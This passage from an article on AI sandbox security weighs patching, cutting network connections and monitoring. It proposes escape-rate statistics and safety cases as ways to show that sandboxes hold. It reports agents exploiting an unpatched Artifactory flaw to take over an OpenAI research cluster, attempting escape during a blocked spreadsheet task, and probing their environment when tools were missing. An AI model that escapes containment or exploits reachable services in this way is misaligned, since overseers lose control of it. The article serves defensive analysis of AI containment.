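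Patching is the least controversial of the three. Green criticises OpenAI for leaving a weeks-old flaw in the operating system of the rebuilt Artifactory service, and agents used a flaw of this kind when they took over an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. A routine update would have fixed that flaw, but not the still undiscovered ones in Artifactory and at Hugging Face.

Removing connections also protects against unknown flaws, since an agent cannot exploit a service it can't reach. But it limits what the agent can do. A model that trains offline cannot practise on the live web, and a coding agent with no package service cannot install the software its project needs. OpenAI also found that models probed their surroundings most when a tool or connection they expected was missing. The agents' first recorded attempt to get out through Artifactory, on 8 May, came during a spreadsheet task that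 depended on online files the sandbox had blocked. An operator who removes a connection therefore also needs to remove the tasks that depend on it, or give the agent an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising that a task is broken and saying so.

Monitoring doesn't reduce the agent's abilities, but it uses computing power. eWeek puts the increase in computing use at about 20% during development. OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold, which it describes as a significant setback to its research.

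A company can accept such drawbacks more easily in a laboratory than in a product. OpenAI's offline rule covers models in research. When its staff start using a model for ordinary work, it gets access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. The strictest sandboxes will therefore tend to hold the agents that do the least for customers.

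### What would settle the question

If the failures come from a limited stock of mistakes, continued attacks on the same system should find fewer new escapes over time. If capable agents will always find more, the rate of new escapes should stay roughly level, or rise each time a stronger model is used. OpenAI's red-teaming could provide this evidence if the company published how much computing each round of attacks used, how many new escapes the agents found, whether the flaws were already known, and which barriers still held. Individual stories of escape are not enough to settle the question, because nobody publishes how many runs ended in a failed escape attempt.

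The attacks should include groups of agents that share services, since tests of single agents miss the problem Green describes. They should also target a patched, minimal system with no deliberate vulnerabilities, which SandboxEscapeBench was not designed to test. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and outsiders could examine the sandboxes in the same way.

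Even if no agent escapes a sandbox in n independent runs, the true escape rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million ends in an escape, a company would need about three million runs without one. Those results would be unreliable for a more capable model, because the runs tested the sandbox against a weaker one.

This is one reason to ask for an argument as well as a count. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as they are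 for aviation or nuclear power. For a sandbox, a useful safety case would list every service the agent can reach, explain what happens if the agent takes control of each one, and give evidence that the next barrier would hold. An honest safety case written in June 2026 would have had to explain what would keep the agents from reaching the internet if Artifactory failed.
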